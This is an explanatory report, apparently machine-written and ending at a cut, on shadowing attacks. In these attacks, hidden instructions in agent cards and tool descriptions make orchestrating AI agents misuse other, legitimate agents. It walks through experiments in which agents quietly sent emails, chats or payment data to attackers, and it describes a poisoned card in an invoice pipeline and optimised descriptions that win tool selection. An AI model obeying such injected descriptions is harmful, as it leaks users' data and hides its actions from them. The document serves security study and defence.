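# Shadowing attacks between AI agents: hidden instructions in advertised skill descriptions and their spread through delegation

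## How agents advertise skills and delegate work

In a shadowing attack on a group of cooperating AI agents, the description that one agent publishes about itself contains hidden instructions. These instructions change how the group uses a different, legitimate agent, or how that agent behaves. The attack exploits the way agents normally find one another and hand over work.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or a network request, and feeds the results back to the model for its next step. An orchestrator, also called a host agent or client agent in some sources, receives the user's request, chooses other agents and delegates tasks to them. A remote agent, often run by a different organisation,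 accepts delegated tasks over a network.

Companies divide work among agents for fairly mundane reasons. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built from several specialist agents. When three of the specialists had to move out of the assistant's process, Eon's engineers connected them through a shared protocol to avoid writing a separate interface for each one.

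### The A2A protocol

That protocol was Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for discovery and delegation between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The current specification, version 1.0, froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral home for several agent standards. A2A is meant to spare businesses from building a custom connection between every pair of agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

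It is hard to tell how widely companies use A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 backing organisations and lists production uses. Huawei, for instance, uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to the agents inside other apps. But backing a standard takes little effort, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

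The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats remote agents as opaque, meaning that agents cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compare remote agents to black boxes in *A2ASecBench*, a security benchmark for A2A systems. They point out that opacity protects trade secrets and lets a provider rebuild its agent without disrupting anyone else. Opacity also makes a provider's claims hard to check. Before an orchestrator sends the first task, it may have little to go on except the remote agent's description of itself.

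That account is the agent card, a JSON file (structured text that software can parse) in which an agent publishes its name, description, skills and address. By convention the file is at a fixed path on the agent's own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, and anyone can fetch it with an ordinary web request. An orchestrator can also get cards from a registry, or a developer can configure them by hand. A2A has no search function, so the list of candidate agents always comes from outside the protocol. An agent may also offer logged-in clients an extended card with more skills.

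Once the card arrives, the orchestrator's software parses it and gives the model its free text along with the user's request. The model then picks an agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a study of agent cards as a security problem, stresses that no human reviews the card at this point. This is by design, since requiring a person to approve every card would defeat the purpose of automatic discovery.

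After the choice, conventional code takes over for a moment. It reads the list of addresses in the card, takes the first one whose transport it supports, obtains whatever credentials the card calls for and sends a message. A message consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link or structured data. Two details of the message format matter later:

- The format has no field for naming the skill that the client wants. An orchestrator will usually just describe the job in words, and the remote agent's model has to work out from those words what to do.
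- Every message carries a role, either "user" or "agent". "User" here means only that the message came from the client's side, so an orchestrator's request to a remote agent bears the label "user" even when no human wrote a word of it.

The project's guide *Life of a Task* describes two ways the remote agent can respond. It may answer a quick request with a direct message. Otherwise it opens a task, which has an identifier and moves through a fixed set of states: submitted, working, and eventually completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The task can also pause, in the state "input required" when the remote agent needs more information, or "auth required" when it needs someone to authorise a step. The orchestrator follows progress by asking repeatedly, holding a connection open, or registering an address to which the remote agent sends notifications. A status update can include a free-text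 message, such as a question about a missing date.

The specification tells agents to return results as artifacts, such as documents, images or tables of data, and to use messages for communication during the task. Both can hold arbitrary text. The orchestrator adds what it receives to its model's context, and the model then writes either the answer to the user or the next task for another agent.

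A remote agent can itself act as an orchestrator and pass on part of the job. The specification allows for this by letting an agent that lacks an authorisation refer the request back to its client, which can do the same if it is working on somebody else's task. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task passes, each acting on the request of the one before.

### What an agent card contains

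Version 1.0 defines fourteen top-level fields, eight of them mandatory. The last column of the table marks the fields that hold natural language for a model to parse, following Guirao Aguilera and colleagues.

| Field | Required | What it holds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The agent's name | Free text |
| `description` | Yes | What the agent is for | Free text |
| `skills` | Yes | A list of advertised capabilities | Free text inside a structure |
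| `provider` | No | The name and website of the organisation behind the agent | Free text inside a structure |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses for requests, in order of preference | Structured |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number | Structured |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Support for streaming, notifications and protocol extensions | Structured |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | File and data types the agent accepts | Structured |
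| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | File and data types the agent returns | Structured |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Available methods of logging in | Structured |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those methods a client must use | Structured |
| `signatures` | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card | Structured |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A link to documentation | Structured |
| `iconUrl` | No | A link to an icon | Structured |

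Most of the card's text is in `skills`. Each entry describes one advertised capability and must have an identifier, a name, a detailed description and a set of keywords. It may also list example requests. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and an entry describes what the agent is likely to do well without committing the agent to anything. In advice to honest developers, Ghumare says that a routing agent reads the skills when it decides whether to send work at all, so the examples are closer to product copy than to documentation. Card authors therefore have a legitimate reason to write text that sways a model.

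The two kinds of field in the table overlap. `capabilities` counts as structured, but each protocol extension listed in it can have a human-readable description, as can each login method in `securitySchemes`. The specification's field tables set no maximum length for any of these strings. Whether this text reaches a model depends on the orchestrator's developer, who may pass on the entire JSON file or only some of its fields. Passing on fewer fields gives limited protection, because a model can't choose an agent without some account of what the agent does. The trimmed card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a reference page for that company's own service, keeps only five fields, including the name, the description and the skills.

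A provider can sign its card so that clients can verify who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a valid signature is not evidence that the text is true or safe to act on.

### The parallel system for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, predates A2A. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components. The host is the AI application, the client inside it sends requests, and a server offers tools and data. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the model uses each tool's description to decide when to call it. An agent uses MCP to call tools and A2A to hand work to another agent whose inner workings it can't see. Real systems combine them, and a remote agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call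 MCP servers to complete it. The similarity between the protocols matters more here than the difference, because in both of them a model reads a description written by an outside party before deciding what to do. Much of the early evidence on shadowing comes from MCP.

### Context and prompt injection

A model's context is all the text it is given to produce its next output. For an orchestrator, this typically includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the cards of the available agents, and the messages and artifacts returned so far. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts what should follow.

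Prompt injection occurs when text from an untrusted source enters a model's context and the model treats it as an instruction. In the simplest case, an attacker types the text into a chat window. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with extending the idea to indirect prompt injection, where the text is in material that the system retrieves, such as a web page or an email. The user notices nothing odd and may never see the text.

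Injection attacks are harder to prevent in language models than in databases. If a careless program pastes a customer's name straight into a database command, any commands hidden in the "name" can run. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database works out the structure of the command first and never treats the data as part of it. A language model has no such step. It processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's card through the same network, as the same kind of token. Developers mark where each portion begins and train models to give some portions more weight than others, which lowers the rate at which injected text works. But the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which no separate mechanism enforces.

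Agent cards can contain legitimate instructions, so a model that learned to ignore every instruction in data would fail in useful cases as well. For example, a card may state that its agent accepts only plain text and needs the source language named in each request. This is information about the agent, but it is also, in effect, an instruction to whoever delegates to it, and an orchestrator that disregarded it would send requests that fail. The orchestrator needs to follow a card's reasonable conditions for using that card's own agent and disregard any other instructions. Telling the two apart requires judging the text's meaning and purpose, which no check on its format can do.

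Cards also differ from web pages in when they take effect. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues place the critical boundary at the moment a card's text enters the orchestrator's context, before the remote agent has received any task. An operator who watches only the traffic to and from remote agents could miss that step.

### An invoice pipeline

A small example makes the roles concrete. A manufacturer uses an orchestrator to handle invoices from its suppliers, with four other agents to help. The Extractor pulls the text and figures out of a scanned invoice. The Translator puts foreign-language invoices into English. The Checker compares each invoice with the purchase order and with the bank details on file for the supplier. The Payer schedules the transfer. The manufacturer runs the Extractor, the Checker and the Payer itself and buys the translation from an outside firm, whose card looks like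 this:

```json
{
  "name": "Translator",
  "description": "Translates business documents into English. Leaves figures, dates and account numbers unchanged.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Translations Ltd",
    "url": "(the firm's website)"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(the service's secure web address)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
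      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "translate-invoice",
      "name": "Invoice translation",
      "description": "Translates the text of a supplier invoice from Polish, German or Spanish into English.",
      "tags": ["translation", "invoices"],
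      "examples": ["Translate this Polish invoice into English."]
    }
  ]
}
```

Everything in this card is harmless, and we assume it is true. The orchestrator loads the Translator's card and the other three when it starts up. An employee then uploads an invoice from a Polish supplier and asks the orchestrator to process it. The orchestrator sends the scan to the Extractor, which returns an artifact with the supplier's name, the amount, the due date, the bank account and the Polish description of the goods. The orchestrator has the Translator put the Polish text into English, then sends the figures and the translation to the Checker. If the purchase order number is missing, the Checker moves its task to "input required" and the orchestrator asks the employee for the number. Once the Checker confirms that everything matches, the orchestrator writes a task for the Payer that states the amount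 and the account. When the Payer reports completion, the orchestrator tells the employee the payment is on its way.

The Translator has no access to the bank and normally exchanges no messages with the Payer. Its card, however, stays in the orchestrator's context throughout, including when the orchestrator's model writes the payment request.

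## What a shadowing attack is

In April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a trusted MCP server with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding two numbers. When a user asked Cursor to send an email, it sent the email to the attacker's address, even if the user had named another recipient. They reported the experiment in *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

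The cause was the adding tool's description. After a first line about adding numbers, the researchers had written a passage meant only for the model. They claimed that the adding tool affected the email tool, so that while both were present, the model had to send every email to one particular address and put the real recipient in the body of the message, supposedly to avoid a problem with proxies. They told the model not to bother the user with this detail, and warned that the application would crash and lose data if the model put the real recipient in the recipient field.

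The attack only required Cursor to load the adding tool's description, not to call the tool, so the tool's code could have been harmless. Beurer-Kellner explains in a separate post that most MCP clients join the descriptions of all connected tools into one prompt, which the model treats as part of its standing instructions. The passage about proxies was therefore already in the model's context when it filled in the email tool's recipient field. The threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP does not isolate servers from one another by default, so nothing confined the description to its own tool.

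The user had little chance of noticing. Cursor listed the adding tool but did not display its description, which contained the instructions in plain English. The agent never mentioned the change of recipient in its replies, and the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the email call. Cursor asked users to confirm tool calls, but in a companion experiment the confirmation window left out part of the input even when expanded.

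A later Invariant Labs demonstration exploited this window. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a supposed fact-of-the-day tool that changed how the agent used a trusted WhatsApp tool. The fact tool's description contained instructions to send the user's message to the attacker's number and to add the user's recent chats after a long run of spaces. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the spaces pushed the stolen chats out of view. The attacker's number was still visible, so a careful user could have cancelled the call.

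### How often it works

Invariant Labs showed that the email attack can succeed but reported no success rate. *MCPXKIT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing MCP security, later reported success rates above 70% for shadowing. Each attack was run only ten times per case, which is a small sample. The criterion for success was also broad, because a run counted if the agent either used the malicious tool or produced results in line with the attack's aim.

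Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, come closer to testing whether the malicious tool matters once the model has read its description. They gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 50 cases in which one tool's description was written to make the model call a second, legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. The tool with the malicious description never ran. They call these cases tool poisoning, but the cases follow the same pattern as the email experiment.

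The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack met the experimenters' criterion, was 53.3% for models whose makers advertise tool use as a main goal of training and about 46% for general-purpose models. When Syed and Yasaei presented the malicious description as catalogue text for a tool that the model explicitly could not call, the rate fell to about 25% in both groups. Making the malicious tool available therefore helps the attacker, but its description can redirect another tool even when the malicious tool is unavailable.

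These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Syed and Yasaei used a generic catalogue of 16 tools and gave the attacks conspicuous targets. When they tested the same ten models on cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built from real MCP servers, attack success rates ranged from 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16% to 73% on their own cases.

### From tools to agents

Solo.io, a company that sells networking software, extends the idea to A2A in *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents*. Its MCP example copies the structure of the Invariant Labs text, replacing the adding tool with a symptom checker and email with a hospital billing tool. For A2A, Solo.io imagines a malicious agent that advertises an ordinary clinical skill, such as analysing laboratory results, and hides instructions in the skill's description for other agents to change how they handle patient data. Later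 agents in the workflow become compromised without detecting it. In one variant, trusted clinical agents begin to include encoded patient information in their outputs. Solo.io suggests that the compromise could begin anywhere in the chain and spread in both directions.

This was a vendor's illustrative scenario, with no experiment behind it. It also omits an important step, which is how the malicious description reaches the remote agent. In the email experiment, a single model read the malicious description and filled in the recipient's address. A2A divides those roles between agents. The orchestrator's model reads the cards, while each remote agent has its own model and normally has no reason to see the cards the orchestrator has collected.

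A poisoned card could therefore affect a legitimate agent in two ways. The orchestrator might use that agent differently, for example by sending it an altered request, which is close to what Invariant Labs demonstrated. Or the legitimate agent might start to follow the attacker's instructions itself, but for that the instructions have to reach it. An orchestrator could copy them into a task, which would be forward spread, from a delegating agent to the agents that receive its tasks. An agent that had picked up the instructions could also repeat them in its reply to the agent that delegated the task, which would be backward spread. Solo.io's scenario depends on instructions passing between agents, and an experiment with only one model can't show whether this happens.

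### Competing meanings of "shadowing"

Invariant Labs and Solo.io use "shadowing" for an attack that changes how a separate, legitimate component behaves. Other security researchers use the word for different attacks.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, uses "shadowing" to mean imitation, where a rogue agent publishes a card that mimics a legitimate agent's card, with a similar name, similar skills or a deliberate near-misspelling. Unit 42 lists hidden instructions in cards separately, as description poisoning. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a blog post by Fu, Chen and colleagues also published by Palo Alto Networks, defines agent card shadowing as cloning a legitimate agent's skills. In its example, an attacker copies a card and changes the address for requests and some of the skill descriptions.

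Anbiaee and colleagues, in their comparison of agent protocols, describe "runtime workflow shadowing", in which the system selects the correct tool or agent but an attacker already in the path modifies the output. Some definitions are loose enough to cover more than one of these attacks. For example, Elena Cross, quoted by Willison, writes that a malicious server can "override or intercept" calls to a trusted one.

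The invoice pipeline from the previous section shows how far apart the meanings are:

| Meaning | Example in the invoice pipeline | Does the attacker's component have to handle any work? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering another component's behaviour | Text in the Translator's card makes the orchestrator change its request to the Payer | No |
| Imitating a legitimate agent | A lookalike "Checker" receives invoices and approves false ones | Yes |
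| Changing outputs from within the path | An intermediary replaces the bank account in the Extractor's results | Yes |

In the rest of this report, "shadowing attack" has the first meaning in the table and covers instructions in tool descriptions as well as in agent cards. The other two attacks already have clear names, impersonation and tampering, and need different defences. An impostor has to pass for somebody else, so an orchestrator that verifies who published each card has a good chance of catching it. But in a shadowing attack, the Translator's provider can publish under its own name, with a valid signature, and still include an instruction about payments.

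This definition is narrower than the one in *MCP-38*, which also includes instructions in a tool's responses. These instructions can have similar effects, but they enter the context only after the agent has called the tool. Instructions in a remote agent's responses belong with backward spread.

### A poisoned card in the invoice pipeline

Suppose the firm behind the Translator turns dishonest, or somebody breaks into its website and replaces the card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a break-in at a legitimate provider more severe than a provider that was malicious from the start, because the attacker inherits any trust the provider earned through earlier vetting.

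The new card matches the harmless one except for a few extra sentences in the description of the translation skill. In them, the attacker claims that a summary of every payment must also go to an "archive" address for record keeping. The attacker controls that address. The added sentences look much like the handling requirements an honest provider might include. They don't name the Payer, and they contain no obvious command to ignore earlier instructions.

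Suppose also that the Payer can email a summary of each transfer to any address listed in its task, which the manufacturer uses to notify suppliers. An employee uploads an English invoice from an Irish supplier, so the orchestrator never calls the Translator. The Extractor returns the figures and the Checker confirms them. When the orchestrator's model writes the Payer's task, the Translator's card is still in the model's context, and the model adds the archive address to the recipients. The Payer transfers the right amount to the right account, then emails the summary to both the supplier and the attacker. The orchestrator correctly tells the employee that the payment is on its way.

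The manufacturer has lost no money so far, but the attacker now has a record of whom it pays, how much and when. That record would help anyone send the manufacturer convincing false invoices. The Translator received no task and sent no reply, so it would not appear in a log of delegated tasks.

Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

1. The orchestrator's software must pass the poisoned text to the model. Google's sample A2A host agent provides a route for such text: Fu and colleagues show that it fetches a card for each remote agent address at start-up, combines the cards into one string and places that string in the model's root instruction.
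2. The text must still be in the context when the model writes the Payer's task. An orchestrator that loaded only the cards relevant to each invoice would have left the Translator's card out.
3. The model must accept the claim as a rule that applies to work outside the Translator's own job. The test results above suggest that models sometimes do this and often don't.
4. The attacker must guess correctly what else the system does. An agent that translates invoices probably works alongside one that pays them, so a reference to payment summaries is a reasonable bet. Invariant Labs had an easier task, because the researchers knew the exact name of the email tool.
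5. Some legitimate agent must have both the ability and the permission to do what the attacker wants. If the Payer could write only to addresses on file, the extra address would achieve nothing.
6. The Payer must carry out the altered request, and no person or program may stop it. In the email experiment the model filled in the recipient field directly. Here the Payer's own model still has to interpret the request, so the attack has one more chance to fail.

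The manufacturer can influence most of these conditions through the design of the orchestrator and the Payer, but it has the least control over whether the model treats the claim as true.

### Shadowing and ordinary card poisoning

Card poisoning means placing instructions or misleading claims in an agent card to influence the model that reads it. Shadowing is a special case. Ordinary card poisoning involves only the orchestrator and the agent that published the card, and doesn't change any third agent's behavior or task. The Translator's provider might invent an accuracy score to win more work, or tell orchestrators to include the company's bank details in every translation request. The provider profits from either trick only if the orchestrator calls the Translator.

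Invariant Labs also tested the ordinary kind, using another version of the adding tool. The description told Cursor to read a private login key from the user's computer and pass it to the adding tool as an extra argument. Blocking all calls to that tool's server would have protected the key, which had to travel through the malicious tool, but not the emails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a formal model of an agent that works from a fixed plan to prove that revoking access only to the server that supplied the malicious description does not stop shadowing, because the harmful message goes out through the trusted mail server.

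The distinction depends on where the effect falls, and the same writing techniques can serve both kinds of attack. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide card manipulation into ten types in three groups: manipulating selection, misrepresenting capabilities and evading detection. They classify attacks by how the attacker manipulates the card and deliberately leave out the later consequences, so shadowing attacks can fall under several of their types. For example, an attacker could write a shadowing instruction as an open command or bury it in a large amount of harmless text.

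Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, a guide to the company's scanner for MCP tools, offers a rough practical test, which is whether a tool's description refers to a tool from another server. The scanner gives this a separate code from prompt injection in a description, on the principle that servers should be self-contained. The test works less well for agent cards. The poisoned Translator card mentions payment summaries without naming any agent, and an honest card might have a good reason to mention another agent, such as the one that prepares its input.

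Some attacks fall near the boundary. In one *MCPXKIT* test, the attacker used a tool description to tell the model that an existing tool was deprecated and that it should use the attacker's replacement. The model did so in more than 80% of trials. The description concerns another tool, as in shadowing, but ordinary poisoning is the better label because the attacker's tool does the work in place of the legitimate one. An attack can still be shadowing if the model calls the attacker's tool. In some of the 24 cases that Syed and Yasaei built to test cross-tool shadowing, the user's task naturally calls the tool with the malicious description. In others, that tool stays in the background as a supposed source of rules. Both kinds of case contain an instruction that takes effect when the model uses the other tool.

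## How a card steers the agent that reads it

An orchestrator's model uses the cards in its context to plan what steps a request needs and what information to include in each, and to choose an agent for each step. A card's text can influence both the plan and the choice of agent. In the invoice pipeline, the poisoned Translator card changed the plan by adding a recipient for the payment summary. A different card might change the choice of agent, for instance by exaggerating the Translator's abilities so that the orchestrator also sends it the Checker's work.

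An attacker usually needs an instruction or a false rule to change the model's plan, because the model has to do something the user never asked for. Changing which agent the model chooses can take much less, since the attacker may only need its agent to look like the best candidate, which every honest provider also wants.

### Changing the plan

Keysight, a company that sells tools for testing networks, demonstrated a changed plan with A2A cards. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, describes a simulated service in which a host agent takes hotel bookings from users and delegates them to a remote agent. The description in a remote agent's card, apparently the hotel agent's own, contains a malicious instruction. The attack has five steps:

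1. The host fetches the cards of its remote agents and stores them. It does this at start-up or on a schedule, so the poisoned description is already there when the first user arrives.
2. A user sends a booking request with a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. At this stage only the host has the data.
3. The host's software builds a planning prompt from its standing instructions, the booking request, the full set of stored cards and a list of tools. It asks the model which agent should handle the booking and what steps to take.
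4. The model returns a plan with an extra action at the start, which sends the entire booking, payment details included, to a web address that the attacker controls. The plan then continues with a normal delegation to the hotel agent.
5. The host's software carries out both actions in that order.

The delegation goes ahead as usual, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect a leak.

The planning prompt was ordinary, since a model needs the request, the candidates and the tools to plan a booking. But the prompt put the user's payment details next to a stranger's instruction and gave the model a way to send data out.

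The model had five tools, which let it fetch a web page, send data to a web address, delegate a task, list its tools or run Python code. The attack used the tool for sending data, and Keysight mentions no restriction on the addresses it accepted. The Python and page-fetching tools might also have worked, since code can make web requests and a request for a page can carry data in the web address. Without any of these three tools, the model would have had to write the booking data into a task for another agent, and the attack would have depended on what that agent did with it. The orchestrator in the invoice pipeline is in this position, which is why the attacker there needed the Payer's ability to send email.

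Keysight's simulation therefore shows only part of a shadowing attack. The card changed how the host used a legitimate tool, much as the adding tool's description did in the Invariant Labs email experiment. But the hotel agent received an ordinary booking, and no other agent received an altered task.

Keysight illustrates each step with captured network traffic, which is good evidence that the sequence happened in the system it built. It gives no success rate, so the attack might work nearly every time or only occasionally. Keysight also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its testing product, CyPerf, simulates this attack so customers can check whether their security equipment blocks the traffic.

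In an earlier talk, *One Agent to Rule Them All* (Black Hat SecTor, 2025), Cohen locates the weakness in the same place and argues that copying the text of an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions creates a backdoor. The abstract lists denial of service, data theft, phishing and lateral spread among the results, all of which supposedly look like normal behaviour to the user.

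Cohen also proposes getting the malicious agent installed by exploiting people's trust in chatbots and chatbots' tendency to make things up. Presumably a chatbot recommends an agent that doesn't exist, and the attacker publishes one under that name. This would help with any card attack, since somebody has to add the card to the system.

The claim about lateral spread matters most for shadowing, but the abstract doesn't explain how the spread works or give any success rates. Cohen's employer, Zenity, also sells a security platform for AI agents, which it promotes on *Black Hat SecTor*, the page announcing the talk.

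### Winning the choice of agent

*Agent In the Middle*, by the SpiderLabs research team at the security company LevelBlue, describes a very small test in which a host chose among four dummy agents with fixed responses. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose description contained a claim to do everything well and a request to be picked every time. The host's instructions were to use the most appropriate agent, judging by the cards. When the tester asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host's model chose the rogue agent.

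In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but then decided against it, partly because "the instruction says Rogue always prioritizes its tasks". This instruction came from the rogue agent's own card, not from the host's developer, but the model had begun to treat it as a rule. Such reasoning is useful evidence, though it is not a reliable record of what caused an output.

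LevelBlue describes an attacker who has already broken into a minor agent and can see only the tasks that agent receives. The attacker could rewrite the agent's card to draw in the tasks meant for all the other agents, along with the user data in them. The attacker could also send back false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate.

In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) measured how often hidden instructions in an agent's description led a router to pick that agent. They used AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, to set up a system with four honest agents and one malicious agent. The malicious agent failed at every task, so a router choosing on ability would never have picked it. When its description contained hidden instructions, AutoGen's router picked it for 75.3% of questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and 67.3% of questions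 from a set of harder reasoning problems. A random choice among the five agents would have picked it 20% of the time.

When Alsheich and colleagues replaced AutoGen's router with one that never reads descriptions, the rate on the general-knowledge questions fell to 0.2%, which is fairly direct evidence that the description had caused the higher rate. There is also some evidence from A2A itself. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses the attacker controlled.

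### Persuasion without instructions

In the SpiderLabs test, the rogue card contained both an exaggerated claim and a request. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat these as separate attacks, calling the first ranking manipulation and the second indirect injection. The distinction matters because a filter that looks for commands can catch a request but may miss an exaggerated claim.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested the effect of a card's wording alone. They took the agent-selection step from a sample A2A system and gave it 106 requests to book plane tickets. For each request, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose one card from a list. The researchers duplicated the ticketing agent's card and changed one feature at a time.

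| Difference between the two cards | Card the models favoured | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | The shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description appeared three times over | The repeated description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive in tone, the other negative | The positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were closer in tone | The more positive description | 84% |

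The long name backfired, since the models nearly always picked the original. Repeating the description worked, although it added no new information. In that trial, the remaining choices all went to the system's own orchestrator agent, which the models tended to pick when the request was vague, such as one for help booking a family trip.

The 98% result for positive against negative descriptions is less informative than it looks, because no provider would publish a negative description of its own agent. The 84% result for descriptions of similar tone is closer to a real market, where every card is at least mildly flattering. A model with no preference would choose each of two near-identical cards about half the time, so 84% is still a strong preference. Qiao and colleagues don't mention shuffling the cards in any of the trials, and models sometimes favour an option because of its place in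 a list, so card order may have affected all of these results.

These preferences may be reasonable. A fuller description often does come from a more careful provider, and a model has to choose between otherwise identical cards on some basis. But an attacker can easily produce the same signals.

### Getting onto the shortlist

The tests described so far showed the model every card. A system with thousands of tools or agents can't do that, so it usually adds a search step to narrow the options. Shi, Yuan and colleagues attacked both the search and the model's selection in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026. Their work concerns tools, not agent cards.

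In the systems studied, a retriever first converts the request and every tool description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It passes the *k* descriptions closest to the request, five by default, to a language model, which reads them and picks one. A malicious description must therefore be among those *k* before it can influence the model.

Shi and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. Let *q₁* to *qₘ* be sample requests, *D* the existing tool descriptions and *d* the malicious one. The attacker looks for the *d* that maximises

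(1/*m*) · Σᵢ 1[ *E*(*qᵢ*, Top-*k*(*qᵢ*; *D* ∪ {*d*})) = *d* ]

Top-*k* is the retriever's shortlist for a request, and *E* is the model's choice from that shortlist. The term in square brackets is 1 when the choice is *d* and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the share of requests for which the model chooses the malicious tool.

The attacker in this study can't see the real retriever, the real model, the other tools or the users' requests. Shi and colleagues therefore built a replica from parts that any attacker could get, with invented requests and invented competing tools. They divided the malicious description into two parts and prepared each for one step:

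- **The part for the retriever** summarises the abilities that the sample requests call for. A description of an ability is close in meaning to requests for it, so the retriever ranks the tool highly.
- **The part for the model** comes from trial and error. One language model proposes rewordings, another stands in for the target, and a program keeps the versions that win most often. The search can stop once a version wins on every sample request.

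The attack needed only five sample requests per task. Shi and colleagues tested it on two tool collections, using seven tasks for each collection and 100 phrasings of each task. GPT-4o picked the malicious tool in 96.43% of trials with a collection of 199 tools, and in 85.14% with a collection of 9,650, even though the attacker had added only one description. Without the attack, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool at least 98% of the time in both collections. A second version, which used the internal workings of the replica's models, did about as well.

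In a further test on a single task, with only the part written for the retriever, the tool reached the shortlist every time, but the model picked it in just 5% of trials. With only the part written for the model, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of trials and was picked in 63%, so the model nearly always picked it when it was shortlisted. With both parts, the model picked the tool in 99% of trials.

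Hand-written injections did far worse, succeeding between 0.4% and 32% of the time in the smaller collection. Shi and colleagues explain that such text has little to do with the user's request, so the retriever seldom passes it on. A blunt request was enough in the SpiderLabs test, but that host had no retriever, and its model saw all four cards. A small system such as the invoice pipeline would probably also show its model every card, so the low rates for hand-written text may understate the risk there. A large marketplace of agents would be more like the systems that Shi and colleagues attacked.

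An explicit request to be chosen also makes an attack detectable by both people and automated defences, according to *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026). The paper finds that only rewriting the description in the style of advertising, with authoritative or exaggerated phrasing, is relatively weak by comparison. Qiao and colleagues found large effects from tone alone, but their cards were otherwise almost identical. Advertising language probably matters most when the candidates differ in little else.

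In all of these tests the attacker's own agent or tool wins the work, which makes them ordinary card or tool poisoning. Shadowing could also work through the choice of agent. Suppose the Translator's card falsely claimed that its translations were already checked against the purchase order. The orchestrator might then skip the Checker, and a false invoice would reach the Payer without the Translator receiving any extra work. None of the selection tests measured whether a card can turn an orchestrator away from someone else's agent. The evidence that descriptions sway choices makes this plausible, but discrediting a competitor or making it seem unnecessary may be harder than self-praise.

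### One genuine card among the copies

Two of the six attacks in A2ASecBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, involve cards. The other four exploit tasks, file links and results. The benchmark's main test system comes from the A2A project's official sample code. In it, a host agent coordinates three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards.

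The first card attack is agent card spoofing, which this report calls impersonation. Li and colleagues had a language model write a genuine card for a practical agent and then make ten altered copies, each with one small change. In some copies, a Cyrillic letter replaced the Latin letter it resembles in the agent's name, the description or a skill. In others, the web address had a suspicious ending, the version number was one step higher, or a feature such as streaming was turned off. A model then had to pick one card, and the attack succeeded if it failed to pick the genuine one.

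The average success rate across five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4, was 0.820 in travel, 0.816 in healthcare and 0.828 in finance. Those look like alarming numbers, but a random choice among eleven cards picks a wrong one 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. The models did better than chance. They found the genuine card in about 18% of trials, twice as often as a random guess would. (The published prompt tells the model to expect ten cards, not eleven, in which case guessing would fail 90% of the time.)

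The same correction applies to a further test in which Li and colleagues varied the number of copies. They conclude that even modest increases make discovery fail almost every time. Random choice alone would produce much of the increase in failures, because with *k* copies and one original it fails *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time.

| Altered copies | Reported attack success rate | Failure rate of a random choice |
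|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10, average over five models | 82–83% | 91% |
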